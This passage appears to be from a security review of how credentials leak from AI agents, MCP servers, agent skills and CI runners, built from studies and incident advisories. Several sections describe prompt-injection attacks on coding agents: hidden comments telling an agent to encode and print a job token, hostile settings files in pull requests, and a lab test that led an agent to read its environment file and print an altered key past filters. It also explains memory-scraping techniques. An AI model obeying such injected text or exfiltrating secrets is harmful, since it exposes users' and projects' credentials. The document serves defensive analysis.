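The researchers also report that the tool missed no leaks (no false negatives). Their check can't support that, because they looked only at servers the tool had flagged. A server whose leak the tool missed would be among the other 9,338, and they don't describe checking any of those.

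A better test is to run a tool on flaws that people have already found by other means. Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026) did this in *Unsafe by Flow* with another taint-analysis tool for MCP servers. Their tool found 30 of the 32 confirmed vulnerabilities they collected. CodeQL with its standard rules found one, because those rules don't recognise how an MCP server receives requests and returns results. The low score shows how much such a search depends on its rules. It doesn't apply to the tool by Yan and colleagues, who built on CodeQL but wrote their own rules.

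Hou and colleagues studied 32 cases, mostly flaws that let an attacker run commands or read files, so their study provides little evidence of how often tokens leak. They then searched 15,452 server repositories and confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers, again focusing on those flaws. Nobody seems to have run a similar search using known token leaks, although published advisories now describe enough of them to start one.

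Even a confirmed path may not matter much in practice if the server runs on the user's own computer, because an infostealer that reads the log could often take the token from the settings file anyway. A log on a company's hosted server may matter more, because it may contain the tokens of many users, and the people who can read it may have no other way to get them. Yan and colleagues don't separate these two kinds of server.

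In another of the study's examples, a server prints an authentication key to standard output. On a hosted server, that line typically goes to the console and the log collector. But a local MCP server uses standard output to exchange messages with the host, so the host would receive the key as a malformed message and might save it in its own log.

### Logs on model hubs

For *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) collected 972,546 public web applications from Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope, which are sites for sharing AI models. These applications aren't MCP servers, but they use similar secrets and logging functions. Any Hugging Face user could read the logs of any public application, because the site let any user request a token that gave access to them, even though it showed the log button only to the application's developer.

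Some of those logs contained access tokens. Hugging Face displays each application in a frame from a separate web domain, where the browser doesn't send the user's sign-in cookie. For private applications and those in developer mode, the site therefore adds an access token to the frame's web address. Popular web servers log every address they receive by default, so they log the token as well.

Gu and colleagues found 1,807 public applications in developer mode, of which 15 (0.8%) leaked access tokens in their logs. Developer mode lets anyone with such a token open a code editor inside the running application, so a thief could change its code and take its secrets. Hugging Face issues these tokens itself, without the consent page an OAuth user would see.

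The number of affected applications could grow quickly because developers copy each other's code. AutoTrain, Hugging Face's tool for training models, used a web server with default logging, and Gu and colleagues counted 32,678 public copies of AutoTrain. A copy is vulnerable to the editor attack only while its developer mode is on.

The researchers also used taint analysis to find applications that log the secrets their developers give them, such as API keys. They flagged 936 applications on Hugging Face and checked 500 by hand, but confirmed only 94 (18.8%). Yan and colleagues confirmed 96%, even though both teams used CodeQL.

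Part of the difference may come from what each team counted as a leak. Gu and colleagues did not count a key as leaked if the application logs only its first few characters or logs it only when a request fails. Yan and colleagues counted tokens that are logged only when someone turns on debug logging. The stricter standard leaves out some real risk, because a key logged after a failed request has still leaked, and the looser standard includes servers that may never have logged a secret.

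If the 18.8% holds for all 936, about 176 applications on Hugging Face leak their secrets in this way. That is 0.13% of the 132,853 applications there that use secrets, compared with 10.4% of the servers in the study by Yan and colleagues.

The tool also missed some leaks. Gu and colleagues examined 100 high-risk applications that it had not flagged and found two that logged secrets, which they describe as a low miss rate. But 30,876 applications both use secrets and write to a log. If 2% of those leaked, the tool would have missed about 600, several times as many as it found. Two cases are too few for a firm estimate, and the 100 applications were all ones that also run system commands, so they may not be typical. Even with 600 more leaks, only around 0.6% of applications would leak secrets.

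The remaining gap probably reflects differences in how the studies searched as well as in the software they examined. Gu and colleagues followed only secrets that a developer had registered with the hub, while Yan and colleagues looked for any value with a name such as `token` or `password`. Searching by name finds secrets from more sources, but it also catches values that aren't secret. The two percentages therefore measure different things, and neither is the share of servers that have an actual OAuth token in a log.

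Gu and colleagues found no confirmed leaks of secrets in the 3,772 Replicate applications whose logs were available. The logs came from runs that developers had shared, often as examples for visitors. Developers are unlikely to pick failed runs as examples, so the logs may leave out the error messages in which secrets tend to appear. Replicate also requires an application to call a special function to read a secret, which may make it harder to print one by accident.

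Gu and colleagues found 138 applications whose code logs credentials that visitors type in, such as OpenAI API keys. When they wrote, Hugging Face had fixed several of the flaws they reported, but not the open logs.

### Repairs that missed a path

The published advisories show that such leaks occur in released software, and that developers often need several attempts to stop them. The developers of n8n-MCP, a server that gives agents access to the automation tool n8n, needed at least two. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-41495 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the server logged details of every request it received over the network, including the bearer token, even when it rejected the request. A rejected token can still be useful to a thief, for example if the user pasted in a token for a different service. Version 2.47.11 fixed the leak.

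The next version still logged the contents of tool calls, which could include OAuth credentials for other services because one of the server's tools manages credentials. OSV's *GHSA-wg4g-395p-mqv3* (2026) reports that version 2.47.13 records only the type and approximate size of the data and the names of its main fields. OSV rates the leak as medium, partly because only a user with a valid login could trigger it. A setting that suppressed console output also reduced the exposure, but OSV calls it fragile. The server skipped these logging lines when it ran locally.

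OpenClaw had a similar problem with error messages. OSV's *GHSA-chf7-jq6g-qrwv* (2026) reports that OpenClaw logged error messages and stack traces (lists of the steps that led to an error) containing its token for the messaging service Telegram. Telegram requires programs to put their token in the web address, so OpenClaw's developers couldn't avoid the risk by moving it to a header. NVD later listed another leak of a Telegram token, in errors from downloading media. A Telegram token is a fixed credential, not an OAuth token, but any program that puts an OAuth token in a web address also has to check every error message for the token.

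Some tokens leak directly into a company's central log. Splunk (2026), whose software many companies use for this log, found that its MCP server app exposed users' session and authorization tokens in readable form in one of Splunk's internal logs. By default, only administrators can read that internal log, but a company can give other staff access. Administrators already have wide powers in Splunk, but with another user's token they could act under that person's name. Version 1.0.3 of the app fixed the problem.

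The clearest OAuth leak was in Google's Agent Development Kit, a library for building agents. The kit includes a plugin that records what agents do in BigQuery, Google's database for analysing large amounts of data. Aikido (2026) reports that versions 1.23.0 to 1.28.1 could record access tokens, refresh tokens and client secrets there in plain text. One database could therefore give a thief everything needed to renew an agent's access.

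Google fixed the plugin in version 1.29.0, and its release notes, *github google/adk-python v1.29.0* (2026), describe the change as removing credentials from the records. No theft is mentioned by Aikido, in the release notes, or in the advisories for Meta Ads MCP, n8n-MCP and Splunk. Installing the new version stops the plugin from recording more tokens, but it doesn't delete those already in the database or in any exported copies. A company that used the affected versions therefore also has to cancel the refresh tokens and replace the client secrets.

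## Experiments with running agents: tokens printed into the model's context

Code studies can show that a program might print a token, but researchers have to run an agent to see whether the token reaches a model. Most of the experiments so far use agent skills, which are installable packages of instructions for the model, often with scripts, that extend what an agent can do. A skill for the developer's issue tracker might explain how to file a ticket and include a script that sends it.

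When the developer asks for a ticket, the model reads the instructions and writes a command that starts the script. As Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, the host then runs the command with the developer's permissions, collects everything the script prints, including error messages, and inserts it into the conversation. The model needs this text to find out whether the tracker accepted the ticket. But if the script's author left in a line that prints the tracker's reply to the sign-in, the model also receives the token in that reply.

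The same line would do less harm in an ordinary program, where the text appears in a terminal window that the developer eventually closes. In an agent, the token can also be copied to places such as the conversation history, logs, the agent's long-term memory and code that the agent writes, according to *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026).

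The model can also repeat the token in an answer or in a call to another tool. An attacker can try to get the token through prompt injection, for example by planting instructions in a web page that the agent reads later in the same conversation. This works only if the model follows the instructions and the agent can send text to the attacker, for example by posting a public comment.

### 3,156 skills with planted credentials

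Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, ran 3,156 skills to see which ones leak credentials. They took a random tenth of the 170,226 skills on the marketplace SkillsMP (17,022 skills) and searched the instructions and code for signs that a skill prints, saves or sends a credential, or could be prompted to reveal one. They ran the skills that showed these signs.

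Each skill ran in its own isolated container, with Claude Code as the agent. The researchers planted mock credentials where skills usually look for them, such as in environment variables and settings files. These had the same format as real credentials, such as Amazon cloud keys and OpenAI API keys, and each contained a marker unique to one skill. If a marker turned up in printed output, network traffic or an unexpected file, the researchers knew which skill had leaked the credential.

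The researchers ran every skill three times on an ordinary task and three times on a task in which the agent read hostile content, such as a web page with an instruction to output the API key. They kept a skill for review if it leaked in at least two of the ordinary runs or in any of the runs with hostile content, and 1,427 skills met these criteria.

Many of these skills were working properly, since a skill for a paid service has to send that service its key. Three of the researchers therefore compared each skill's behaviour with its documentation. They cleared 907 skills and confirmed leaks in 520, of which they judged 437 negligent and 83 malicious. The table shows how the 437 negligent skills leaked credentials. A skill can appear in more than one row.

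| How the credential leaked | Issues | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Printed or logged output | 1,007 | 352 |
| Written directly into code, documentation or settings | 249 | 107 |
| Passed in a command's arguments or a web address | 110 | 77 |
| Left behind in temporary files, command history or similar | 5 | 5 |

Most of the printed credentials came from debugging lines that developers had left in the skill when they published it. Developers fixed 91.6% of the cases of credentials written into the code after the researchers reported them. The same credentials remained in more than 50 forks (copies of a project that other people maintain), so only cancelling a credential would have made it harmless.

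Malicious skills can often steal a credential without it entering the model's context. One skill advertised weather forecasts, but its script read the user's credential file and sent it to an address the attacker controlled. SkillsMP removed all 83 malicious skills.

### How many skills leak in ordinary use

According to Chen and colleagues, 466 of the 520 skills (89.6%) leak credentials during normal execution, but the figure appears lower based on their run counts. All 83 malicious skills and 200 of the 437 negligent ones leaked in at least two of the three ordinary runs, for a total of 283 skills (54%). The other 237 negligent skills leaked in at most one ordinary run, so they made the list only because of an attacked run.

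The result of an attacked run may also depend more on the agent than on the skill. The agent could presumably read the planted environment variables and settings files itself, so if it followed the hostile instruction, it could have printed the key even if the skill had no flaw. Chen and colleagues don't describe a control run without the skill, which would have shown whether the agent printed the key on its own.

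Li and colleagues separated the agent's weaknesses from the skills' in a related test, in which the hostile content contained a command for the agent to run. The command ran with 97 of 200 skills. In 95 of those cases, the agent's own command shell ran it before the skill started, and 56 of the 97 skills had no confirmed flaw. The agent used GPT-4o mini, which is much weaker than current models, so the success rate is weak evidence about today's agents. But researchers can mistake an agent's weakness for a skill's with any model.

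Chen and colleagues also counted it as a leak when the marker appeared in printed output, which the host then gave to the model, even if no outsider received the credential. They found that 68 of the 520 skills sent credentials to an attacker's server. For most of the others, a theft would need another step, such as a prompt injection or someone reading a saved conversation.

### A Google skill that printed both tokens

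The clearest OAuth case in the study is a skill that connects agents to Google Workspace. Its script printed the access and refresh tokens to standard output. Chen and colleagues confirmed the leak in their sandbox by planting instructions in content that the agent read.

They also point out that someone could ask the agent to show the tokens. On a developer's own laptop, the person asking is normally the account's owner, who could get the tokens anyway. The risk is greater if colleagues share the agent through a team chat, or if it reads email from strangers.

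Printing the refresh token made this leak more serious because a thief could use it to keep renewing access. Some services also require a client secret for renewal, and a skill may expose that too. In another skill, Chen and colleagues found a client secret in the published code. The developer had encoded it in Base64, which anyone can decode. A thief who found a refresh token for that skill in a saved conversation could get the client secret from the marketplace and use both to renew access.

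Chen and colleagues don't report how many of the 1,007 printing issues involved OAuth tokens. They give a breakdown only for credentials written into the code, where OAuth credentials made up 8.8%. The experiment may also have missed some OAuth leaks, because a mock API key can't complete a sign-in at Google, and a skill that prints the token it receives after a sign-in has nothing to print if the sign-in fails. They don't explain how they supplied tokens to the Google Workspace skill.

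### A stricter count on ClawHub

Li and colleagues looked for code that prints credentials in all 48,682 skills on ClawHub, another large marketplace, as of March 2026. They used taint analysis, the method that Yan and colleagues applied to MCP servers, to follow values from environment variables and credential files to lines that print or log them. The analysis flagged 2,511 skills. In 433 of them, the code next to the printing line also contained a sign of a credential, such as the name of a key.

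One researcher read all 433 cases, and a second independently checked 150 of them and agreed every time. Only 22 skills printed a real secret. Many of the others printed a server's address, a file path, a public client ID, the name of a credential, or a shortened preview of one with most characters hidden.

The 22 are a minimum, because a script can read a secret in one place and print it in another. Li and colleagues checked a random 100 of the 2,075 flagged skills that had no sign of a credential near the printing line. Six were real leaks, and in five of those the secret came from another function or file. If the same share holds for all 2,075, about 125 more skills print a secret, but with such a small sample the true number could be between about 60 and 260.

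The researchers also ran four of the skills their search had flagged for printing credentials. They used fake credentials, and three of the skills leaked them. Four cases are too few to estimate how often flagged skills leak, but they show that some of the leaks found in the code also happen when it runs.

### Why one rate is seven times the other

In the SkillsMP sample, 352 of 17,022 skills (2.1%) printed or logged credentials through negligence. On ClawHub, the 22 confirmed cases and the estimated 125 add up to about 147 of 48,682 skills (0.3%). Because the ClawHub estimate relies on a small sample, the actual rate could be between 0.2% and 0.6%, but even that range is too low for chance alone to explain the difference.

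The marketplaces themselves differ. Only 44% of the skills on ClawHub contain code, and the rest have no printing line to find. Among the skills with code, the rate is about 0.7%. Chen and colleagues don't report how many of their skills contain code, but excluding those without any could only raise their 2.1%, so the gap would still be at least threefold.

Li and colleagues counted a skill only if its own code prints a secret, while Chen and colleagues included skills that leaked only under attack. If all 200 negligent skills that leaked reliably in ordinary runs did so by printing, the SkillsMP rate would be 1.2%, about four times the ClawHub rate for all skills.

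Running a skill can also reveal secrets that a search of its code misses. The ClawHub search started from environment variables and credential files, so it would apparently miss a skill like the one for Google Workspace, which receives its token over the network after a sign-in. The ClawHub figure may therefore be too low for OAuth tokens in particular. The code analysis also covered only Python and JavaScript, although 14% of ClawHub skills include shell scripts.

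The planted credentials could have raised or lowered the SkillsMP rate. They gave every skill something to leak, whereas a real user may never have set up the key that a skill would print. They were also fake, so a real service would have rejected them. Many runs therefore probably ended in an error, and programs often print more when they fail. But a fake key would hide any leak in code that runs only after a successful login. Measuring the effect of each difference would require applying both methods to the same skills.

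Chen and colleagues emphasise that printing and logging caused 73.5% of the negligence issues, while Li and colleagues call such leaks rare. Both can be right, because the 73.5% (1,007 of 1,371 issues) covers only skills that the researchers had already confirmed as leaking, and a skill with five careless printing lines can count five times. Printing is the most common way developers leak a credential by mistake, but about 98% of the skills in the same sample had no confirmed leak of this kind. A rate of 2.1% across all of SkillsMP would still mean about 3,500 skills.

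### Copies in saved conversations

Once a secret is in a conversation, the agent may write it out repeatedly. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, examined 45 saved sessions with GitHub Copilot's agent in the code editor VS Code. The sessions came from the first author's workstation at Intel and covered real work between April and October 2026.

The researchers searched 102,233 records, such as messages and tool calls, for strings that look like credentials. They found them in 1,326 records from 16 of the 45 sessions. Only 44 of these records were user prompts, while 654 were the agent's messages and 628 were arguments the agent passed to tools. A developer who pasted a key into the chat and later deleted that message would probably leave many other copies behind.

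These numbers include many weak matches. The search covered the token formats of GitHub, Amazon and Slack, but also any line that seemed to assign a password, which can match a harmless test value. The 208 high-confidence matches came from just five different tokens. Khan and Kumar K S don't report whether any of the five were OAuth tokens or whether they tested them, but they write that the affected credentials need replacing before anyone else uses the transcripts.

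The study doesn't show how the secrets first entered the conversations. All 1,326 records came from prompts, agent messages or tool arguments, and none came from tool output. It seems more likely that the transcripts or the search omitted tool output than that no tool printed a credential in five months of work. If so, some of the copies could have come from a script's standard output.

Of the 45 saved sessions, 19 spanned more than a day from first to last record, and the longest spanned about 43 days. An infostealer that takes a single saved session could therefore get credentials from weeks of work.

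All of this comes from one developer's computer, and others may handle secrets with more or less care. The figure of 16 sessions out of 45 is therefore a poor guide to how many developers have tokens in their transcripts. The repetition is more likely to be typical, because an agent has to write the token into each command that needs it, unless it can refer to a stored copy.

### Key-like strings on Moltbook

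Some agents publish what they write, often without a person checking it first. Moltbook is a social network, launched in January 2026, where AI agents write the posts and comments. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) scanned nine days of its content, about 137,000 posts and 346,000 comments, and found 572 matches for API key patterns, from 101 of the 27,269 agents. At least one string had the format of an Anthropic key.

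A matching string may be an example from documentation, an expired key or something the model made up in the right format, rather than a live secret. Security was a popular subject on the site, and people who discuss leaked keys often include fake ones. About half of all comments were exact duplicates, so a single string could account for many matches. Zhang and colleagues don't report testing whether any of the keys worked, and they warn that their keyword methods may overcount or undercount cases.

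The scan had no separate category for OAuth tokens. It also can't show how a string reached the agent that posted it. A script may have printed it, the agent may have read it in a settings file or copied it from another post, or the person running the agent may have told it to post a fake key. Even if every match had been a real key, only 0.4% of the agents would have leaked one.

### Comment and Control

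In the cases so far, a secret mostly reached the model by accident. In 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan showed that an outsider can make an agent fetch a secret and publish it. The attack, called Comment and Control, targeted coding agents that run on GitHub Actions, a service that starts jobs automatically when something happens in a code repository. A project can use such an agent to review pull requests, which are proposed changes to its code. Strangers can usually submit pull requests to a public project.

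To review a pull request, the agent has to read text that the attacker wrote. SecurityWeek reports that a specially written pull request title led Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review to run commands and extract credentials, which it then revealed as a security finding or in the job's log. Text in issues and comments led Google's Gemini CLI Action to reveal a full API key, and GitHub's Copilot agent was vulnerable to a similar attack.

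The agent published the stolen credentials on GitHub, so the attacker didn't need a server to receive them. A firewall that blocks unknown addresses wouldn't have stopped this, because the agent needs access to GitHub to do its job. Ganesan attributes the leaks to two weaknesses: the agent could read the secrets in its environment, and it treated a stranger's text as instructions.

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that the three companies paid Guan for the findings. Anthropic paid $100, GitHub (which Microsoft owns) paid $500, and the amount Google paid is unknown. None of them published a security advisory, so users of older versions may not have known they needed to update.

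The stolen credentials were API keys and GitHub tokens. GitHub creates a token automatically for each job, without an OAuth consent page, and that token normally expires when the job ends. An OAuth token in the job's environment would be exposed in the same way.

### Do such attacks still work?

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested similar attacks in live GitHub repositories created for the tests. The eleven attacks targeted agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the open-source project Cline, and included attempts to steal credentials and to make a reviewer miss a malicious change. At least one serious attack worked against each provider's agent.

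The researchers note that, increasingly, the newest models don't follow instructions in the text of a pull request. They had more success adding a settings file to the pull request. Coding agents look for a project's rules in such files, so the agent loaded the attacker's file as if the project's owner had written it.

In one successful theft, the agent found the job's GitHub token in a file where the step that downloads the code had saved it. The sandbox or the network rules had blocked three simpler attempts. Whether a secret leaks therefore depends on where the job stores it and what the agent may access, as well as on the model.

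The tests don't show how many real projects are vulnerable. They covered agents that start without a maintainer's approval, which many projects require for changes from outsiders. For Google's agent, Isbarov and colleagues also changed the setting that starts the job, so that pull requests from outsiders could reach the repository's secrets. But the agents are widely used. In September 2026, a search of GitHub found about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's agent.

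To see how often people attempt such attacks, Nakibly and Babo (*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, 2026) searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub doesn't display to readers but that an agent receives in full. They found 43 attacks on other people's agents. Of these, 19 tried to steal secrets, or about one attempted theft for every 7.5 million items searched.

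Some attackers had prepared carefully. One bug report to the Gemini CLI project contained a hidden message to the agent that looks for duplicate reports. The message named the agent's real command tool and told the agent to put an encoded copy of the job's GitHub token where a later step might print it. GitHub hides secrets it recognises in logs, but it wouldn't have recognised the encoded token.

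The researchers don't report that this attack or any of the others succeeded on GitHub. When they replayed all 43 offline with five models in the agents' place, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. It carried out none after the researchers removed the hidden comments. Their search didn't cover instructions in visible titles, where Guan put the text that hijacked Anthropic's agent, so the true number of attempts could be higher.

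## Forensic reports: tokens read from process memory and environment variables

Malicious code on the agent's machine may be able to read the token from the agent's memory or environment variables without having to deceive the model. Investigators have documented this kind of theft on build systems, the machines that test and publish software. Some coding agents now run on the same machines.

### Why the token is in memory

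The agent's program needs the access token in plain text to file a ticket, even if a credential store protects the saved copy, because the program itself adds the token to the request and encrypts the request. A token broker, a separate service that makes the requests for the agent, can keep the token out of the agent's program.

An agent that sends many requests usually keeps the token in memory for as long as it runs, and copies can remain after it has discarded the token. A program written in a language such as C can overwrite the token with zeros after use, but Python and JavaScript don't let a program change a string once it exists. Putting `Bearer` in front of the token creates a second copy, and the libraries that prepare the request may create more. When the program no longer needs a string, the language frees the memory but normally leaves the contents there until something overwrites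 them. Most leftover access tokens soon expire, but a refresh token that the agent hasn't yet replaced could work for weeks.

A crash dump can also save all or part of a program's memory to disk, including any tokens in the saved portion. Developers sometimes attach these dumps to bug reports, where everyone who handles the report can read them. Administrators can limit dumps or switch them off.

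Operating systems also move data from memory to a swap file on disk when memory runs short, and they write most of memory to disk when a laptop hibernates. Reading these files normally requires administrator rights or physical access to the disk. macOS encrypts its swap file, and full-disk encryption usually protects the swap file on Windows and Linux while the computer is off. In all the thefts described below, attackers took tokens from running programs, not from dumps or swap files.

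### Environment variables and the programs that inherit them

Programs inherit environment variables from the program that starts them, so a token can reach code that doesn't need it. Suppose a developer starts the coding agent with a tracker token in an environment variable, and the agent runs the project's tests. Unless the agent leaves that variable out when it starts the tests, the test program gets the token, and so does every package the tests load. Deleting the variable in the agent afterwards doesn't remove it from programs that already have a copy.

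Environment variables suit fixed secrets better than most OAuth tokens. A program can't normally update the variables of another program that is already running, so an access token passed this way stops working when it expires, and the agent has to keep the replacement somewhere else. API keys don't have this problem, and neither does Claude Code's year-long OAuth token for build systems, which the agent can read from an environment variable.

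### What one program can read of another

An administrator can read the memory of almost any program on Linux and Windows. For ordinary programs, the rules depend on the operating system.

On Linux, a program can by default read the memory and environment variables of other programs under the same account. Many distributions, including Ubuntu, enable a restriction called Yama, which lets a program read the memory only of programs it started, directly or indirectly, so the test program can't read the agent's memory. But Yama doesn't cover environment variables, so the test program can still read the agent's, even if the agent left the token out of the variables it passed on. A program can block both by marking itself "non-dumpable", which also prevents crash dumps. Running the tests under a separate account, or in a container with its own list of processes, has a similar effect.

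Windows normally lets a program read the memory of other programs running under the same account, including their environment variables, unless those programs have higher privileges. Windows also has a stronger protected mode but reserves it for certain system and security software.

macOS is stricter. A program generally needs administrator rights or special permission as a debugger to read another program's memory. Apple's hardened runtime, which most released apps use, blocks even that unless the app's developer allows debugging. An agent that runs in a separately installed copy of Python or Node.js may lack this protection.

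### The tj-actions compromise

On GitHub Actions, an attacker often doesn't have to get around these limits. GitHub runs each job on a temporary virtual machine, called a runner, where programs can get administrator rights without a password. A job usually combines several actions, which are reusable components often written by outside developers. The runner's worker process holds the job's secrets in memory.

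More than 23,000 repositories used the action tj-actions/changed-files, which lists the files that a proposed change affects. On 14 March 2025, *Harden-Runner detection* (Sharma, 2025) reported that an attacker had replaced the action with malicious code. The security company StepSecurity had noticed jobs contacting an unexpected address. The attacker had redirected most of the action's version labels to the malicious code, so projects that asked for an old, trusted version got the malicious code instead.

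This code used administrator rights to read the worker's memory and searched it for the format in which GitHub stores secrets. It then encoded the matches, which got them past GitHub's log filter, and printed them in the job's log. In a public repository, anyone could read the log and decode the secrets. OSV's *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3* dates the exposure to 14 and 15 March and lists 46.0.1 as the fixed version.

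Unit 42's *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* (2025) traces how the attacker gained control of the action. The attacker altered reviewdog/action-setup, a component that the tj-actions project used in its own jobs. One of those jobs then leaked a personal access token for the project's bot account, and the attacker used the token to replace the action. This token probably also came from memory, since some of the code the attacker prepared for reviewdog was identical to the later memory-reading code.

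The first known target was Coinbase's agentkit, a toolkit for AI agents that carry out cryptocurrency transactions. The attacker got a GitHub token with write access to its repository less than two hours before the wider attack. According to Unit 42, the attacker couldn't use Coinbase's secrets or publish a package. The token came from a job in the repository and wasn't one that an agent uses to act for a user.

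GitGuardian (2025) searched for leaked secrets in the logs of about 14,000 repositories whose workflow files mentioned the action. Of 1,104 workflow runs during the attack, 276 showed signs that the malicious code had run. GitGuardian counted 603 exposed secrets, of which 466 (77%) were the temporary tokens that GitHub creates for each job. The other 137 included cloud keys, personal access tokens and tokens for the issue tracker Jira, but GitGuardian doesn't say whether any were OAuth tokens. The owners of another 256 runs had already deleted their logs, so the total was probably higher.

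When GitGuardian tested the secrets, it could confirm only 1% as still valid. By then the temporary tokens had expired and owners had responded quickly, so the figure doesn't show how many secrets the attacker could have used at first. The attacker could use a temporary token only while the job was still running. SC Media UK quotes Henrik Plate, a researcher at Endor Labs, as saying that nobody had observed any attempt to pause a job to allow this. GitGuardian argues that someone planning mass theft would have collected the secrets by a faster method than public logs, and that the attack may have had one particular target. Unit 42's findings about Coinbase fit this explanation.

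### Trivy used the same method on some runners

A year later, attackers took over the releases of Trivy, a program that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Trivy's maintainer, Aqua Security, describes the malicious code in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). On GitHub's own runners, the code used administrator rights to read the worker's memory and looked for secrets in the same format as in the tj-actions attack. Snyk also says the two attacks used the same technique. On runners that companies host themselves, the code instead searched more than 50 file locations.

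The attack code took environment variables on both kinds of runner. Microsoft (2026) observed it on self-hosted runners, where it copied every environment variable and searched settings files for API keys and tokens.

The Trivy attackers encrypted the secrets and sent them to their own server instead of printing them in a log, so they could have used a temporary token within seconds, while its job was still running. The real scan ran afterwards and gave normal results, so the project's developers had little reason to suspect anything. Neither Aqua Security nor Microsoft reports how many secrets came from memory. The campaign later spread to LiteLLM, a gateway that passes programs' requests to language models.

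### A live token stolen from TanStack

In May 2026 an attacker took a token from a runner's memory and used it before it expired. The open-source project TanStack publishes JavaScript packages to the npm registry from GitHub Actions. GitHub gives the publishing job a short-lived OpenID Connect token, a signed statement of which project's job is running, and npm accepts it instead of a stored password as proof that the job may publish. OpenID Connect is an identity standard built on OAuth.

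To get into the publishing job, the attacker submitted a pull request that caused GitHub Actions to save malicious files in a shared cache. The job later loaded those files. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), the malicious code extracted the token from the runner's memory, and the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in about six minutes.

The attackers took the token from the worker's memory, according to NVD and Appwrite's summary of TanStack's postmortem. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) instead says that the attackers "mint" tokens, which suggests that they had GitHub issue new ones. The token's short lifetime gave little protection because the malicious code was already running inside the job that was allowed to use it.

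### Why agents on build systems share the exposure

The tj-actions, Trivy and TanStack attacks stole secrets from build systems, not from agents. But a coding agent that reviews pull requests on GitHub Actions runs as a step in the same kind of job. If the job gives the agent a token as a GitHub secret, the worker process also holds that token in memory, where a malicious action in the same job could read it. A stranger's text may also lead the agent to read the secrets itself, as in Comment and Control.

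In a lab test, Microsoft (2026) extracted an Anthropic API key from Claude Code's GitHub Action. Anthropic's software removed secrets from the environment of shell commands if outsiders could start the job. But the agent's file-reading tool ran inside the agent's own process, which still had the secrets, and Linux exposes a process's environment variables as a file. Microsoft injected instructions that led the agent to read that file and print the key in an altered form, which got past both the model's safeguards and GitHub's secret filter.

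Yama wouldn't have prevented this, because it doesn't stop a process from reading its own environment. Anthropic blocked the tool from reading such files in version 2.1.128, six days after Microsoft reported the flaw. Microsoft had seen other prompt injections in public repositories but didn't report that anyone had stolen a key through this flaw. If the job had kept Claude Code's year-long OAuth token in an environment variable, the same file would have contained it.

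SC Media reports a related flaw in Google's Gemini CLI, which received the maximum severity score of 10. Researchers at Novee Security could get credentials by reading the environment of the parent process. Passing fewer environment variables to the child process doesn't prevent this if the child can still read its parent's. In OpenClaw, the software's check could interpret a command differently from the shell that ran it, which could expose environment variables, including API keys. Cyera's *Claw Chain* reports that the developers have fixed this flaw.

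### Memory leaks that a remote attacker can trigger

Some flaws let an attacker read a server's memory over the network without running code on the machine or deceiving an agent. In May 2026, researchers disclosed one such flaw in Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computers.

Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) explains the flaw. Users can upload a model file to Ollama, and the file includes a figure for how much data it contains. Ollama didn't check that figure against the file's actual size when it converted the model to another format. If the figure was too high, Ollama read past the end of the file's data into whatever else was in memory and saved the result as part of the new model. An attacker could then tell Ollama to send the model to another server. By default, none of these steps required a login.

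Cyera reports that about 300,000 Ollama servers are reachable from the internet but doesn't say how many ran a vulnerable version. GCVE (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database, lists versions before 0.17.1 as affected. Cyera writes that an attacker could take users' conversations and environment variables that contain tokens. GCVE makes only the weaker claim that the leaked memory "may include" API keys and environment variables. Neither source reports that anyone recovered a credential from a real server.

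Most of an agent's OAuth tokens wouldn't be on an Ollama server, because the agent sends Ollama its context but sends a token such as the tracker's to the tracker itself. The token would be in Ollama's memory if a script had printed it into the context, or if someone had put it in an environment variable of the Ollama server. A script printing the token is plausible, since Cyera lists coding agents' tool outputs among the data at risk.

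VPNCentral's *Hackers Can Abuse Ollama Model Uploads to Leak Sensitive Server Memory* describes another leak in the part of Ollama that converts models. No fix was available when CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published its warning on 22 April 2026. This report, too, mentions credentials only as possible contents of the memory.

Miggo's *CVE-2026-54236* describes a less revealing flaw in vLLM, another program for running models. vLLM's error messages contained a memory address. An address doesn't give access to an account, but it helps an attacker exploit a second flaw, because it reduces the possible locations of the program's code or data from about four billion to about eight.

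### Cases involving an agent's own OAuth token

None of these incidents and tests is a confirmed theft of an OAuth token that an agent held for a user. TanStack's token was the most similar, but it belonged to a publishing job. Microsoft's test involved an agent, but it recovered an API key, and only in a lab.

Shen and colleagues include token theft in MCP-38, their list of 38 threats to the Model Context Protocol. They kept a threat on the list only if someone had carried it out, either in a lab or in the real world. For token theft, they rely on prompt injection experiments and a general catalogue of attack techniques. These sources support the broad category but don't show that anyone has read an agent's token from memory.

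Such thefts may still happen without being confirmed, because code that reads another program's memory may leave little trace. GitGuardian could count the secrets from the tj-actions attack only because the attacker had printed them in public logs. A thief has less reason to read memory on a developer's laptop, because many agents save the same tokens in a readable file. Memory is a more useful target on a build server, where a job may receive its secrets only while it runs and never save them to disk.

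## Tests of live servers: tokens taken by hostile or badly built third-party servers

An attacker who runs the server that an agent connects to receives the agent's token with every request, so they don't need to search the agent's memory for it. If an honest operator builds the sign-in badly, an outsider may also be able to collect the token.

### Audience checks and passed-on tokens

If the developer's coding agent reaches the issue tracker through an outside company's server, that company holds an upstream token for the tracker as well as the agent's own token. A dishonest company can use the upstream token for everything the developer approved on the tracker's consent page, and its requests look like normal ones from an approved program. The developer can limit the damage by approving fewer scopes and stop it by revoking the company's access.

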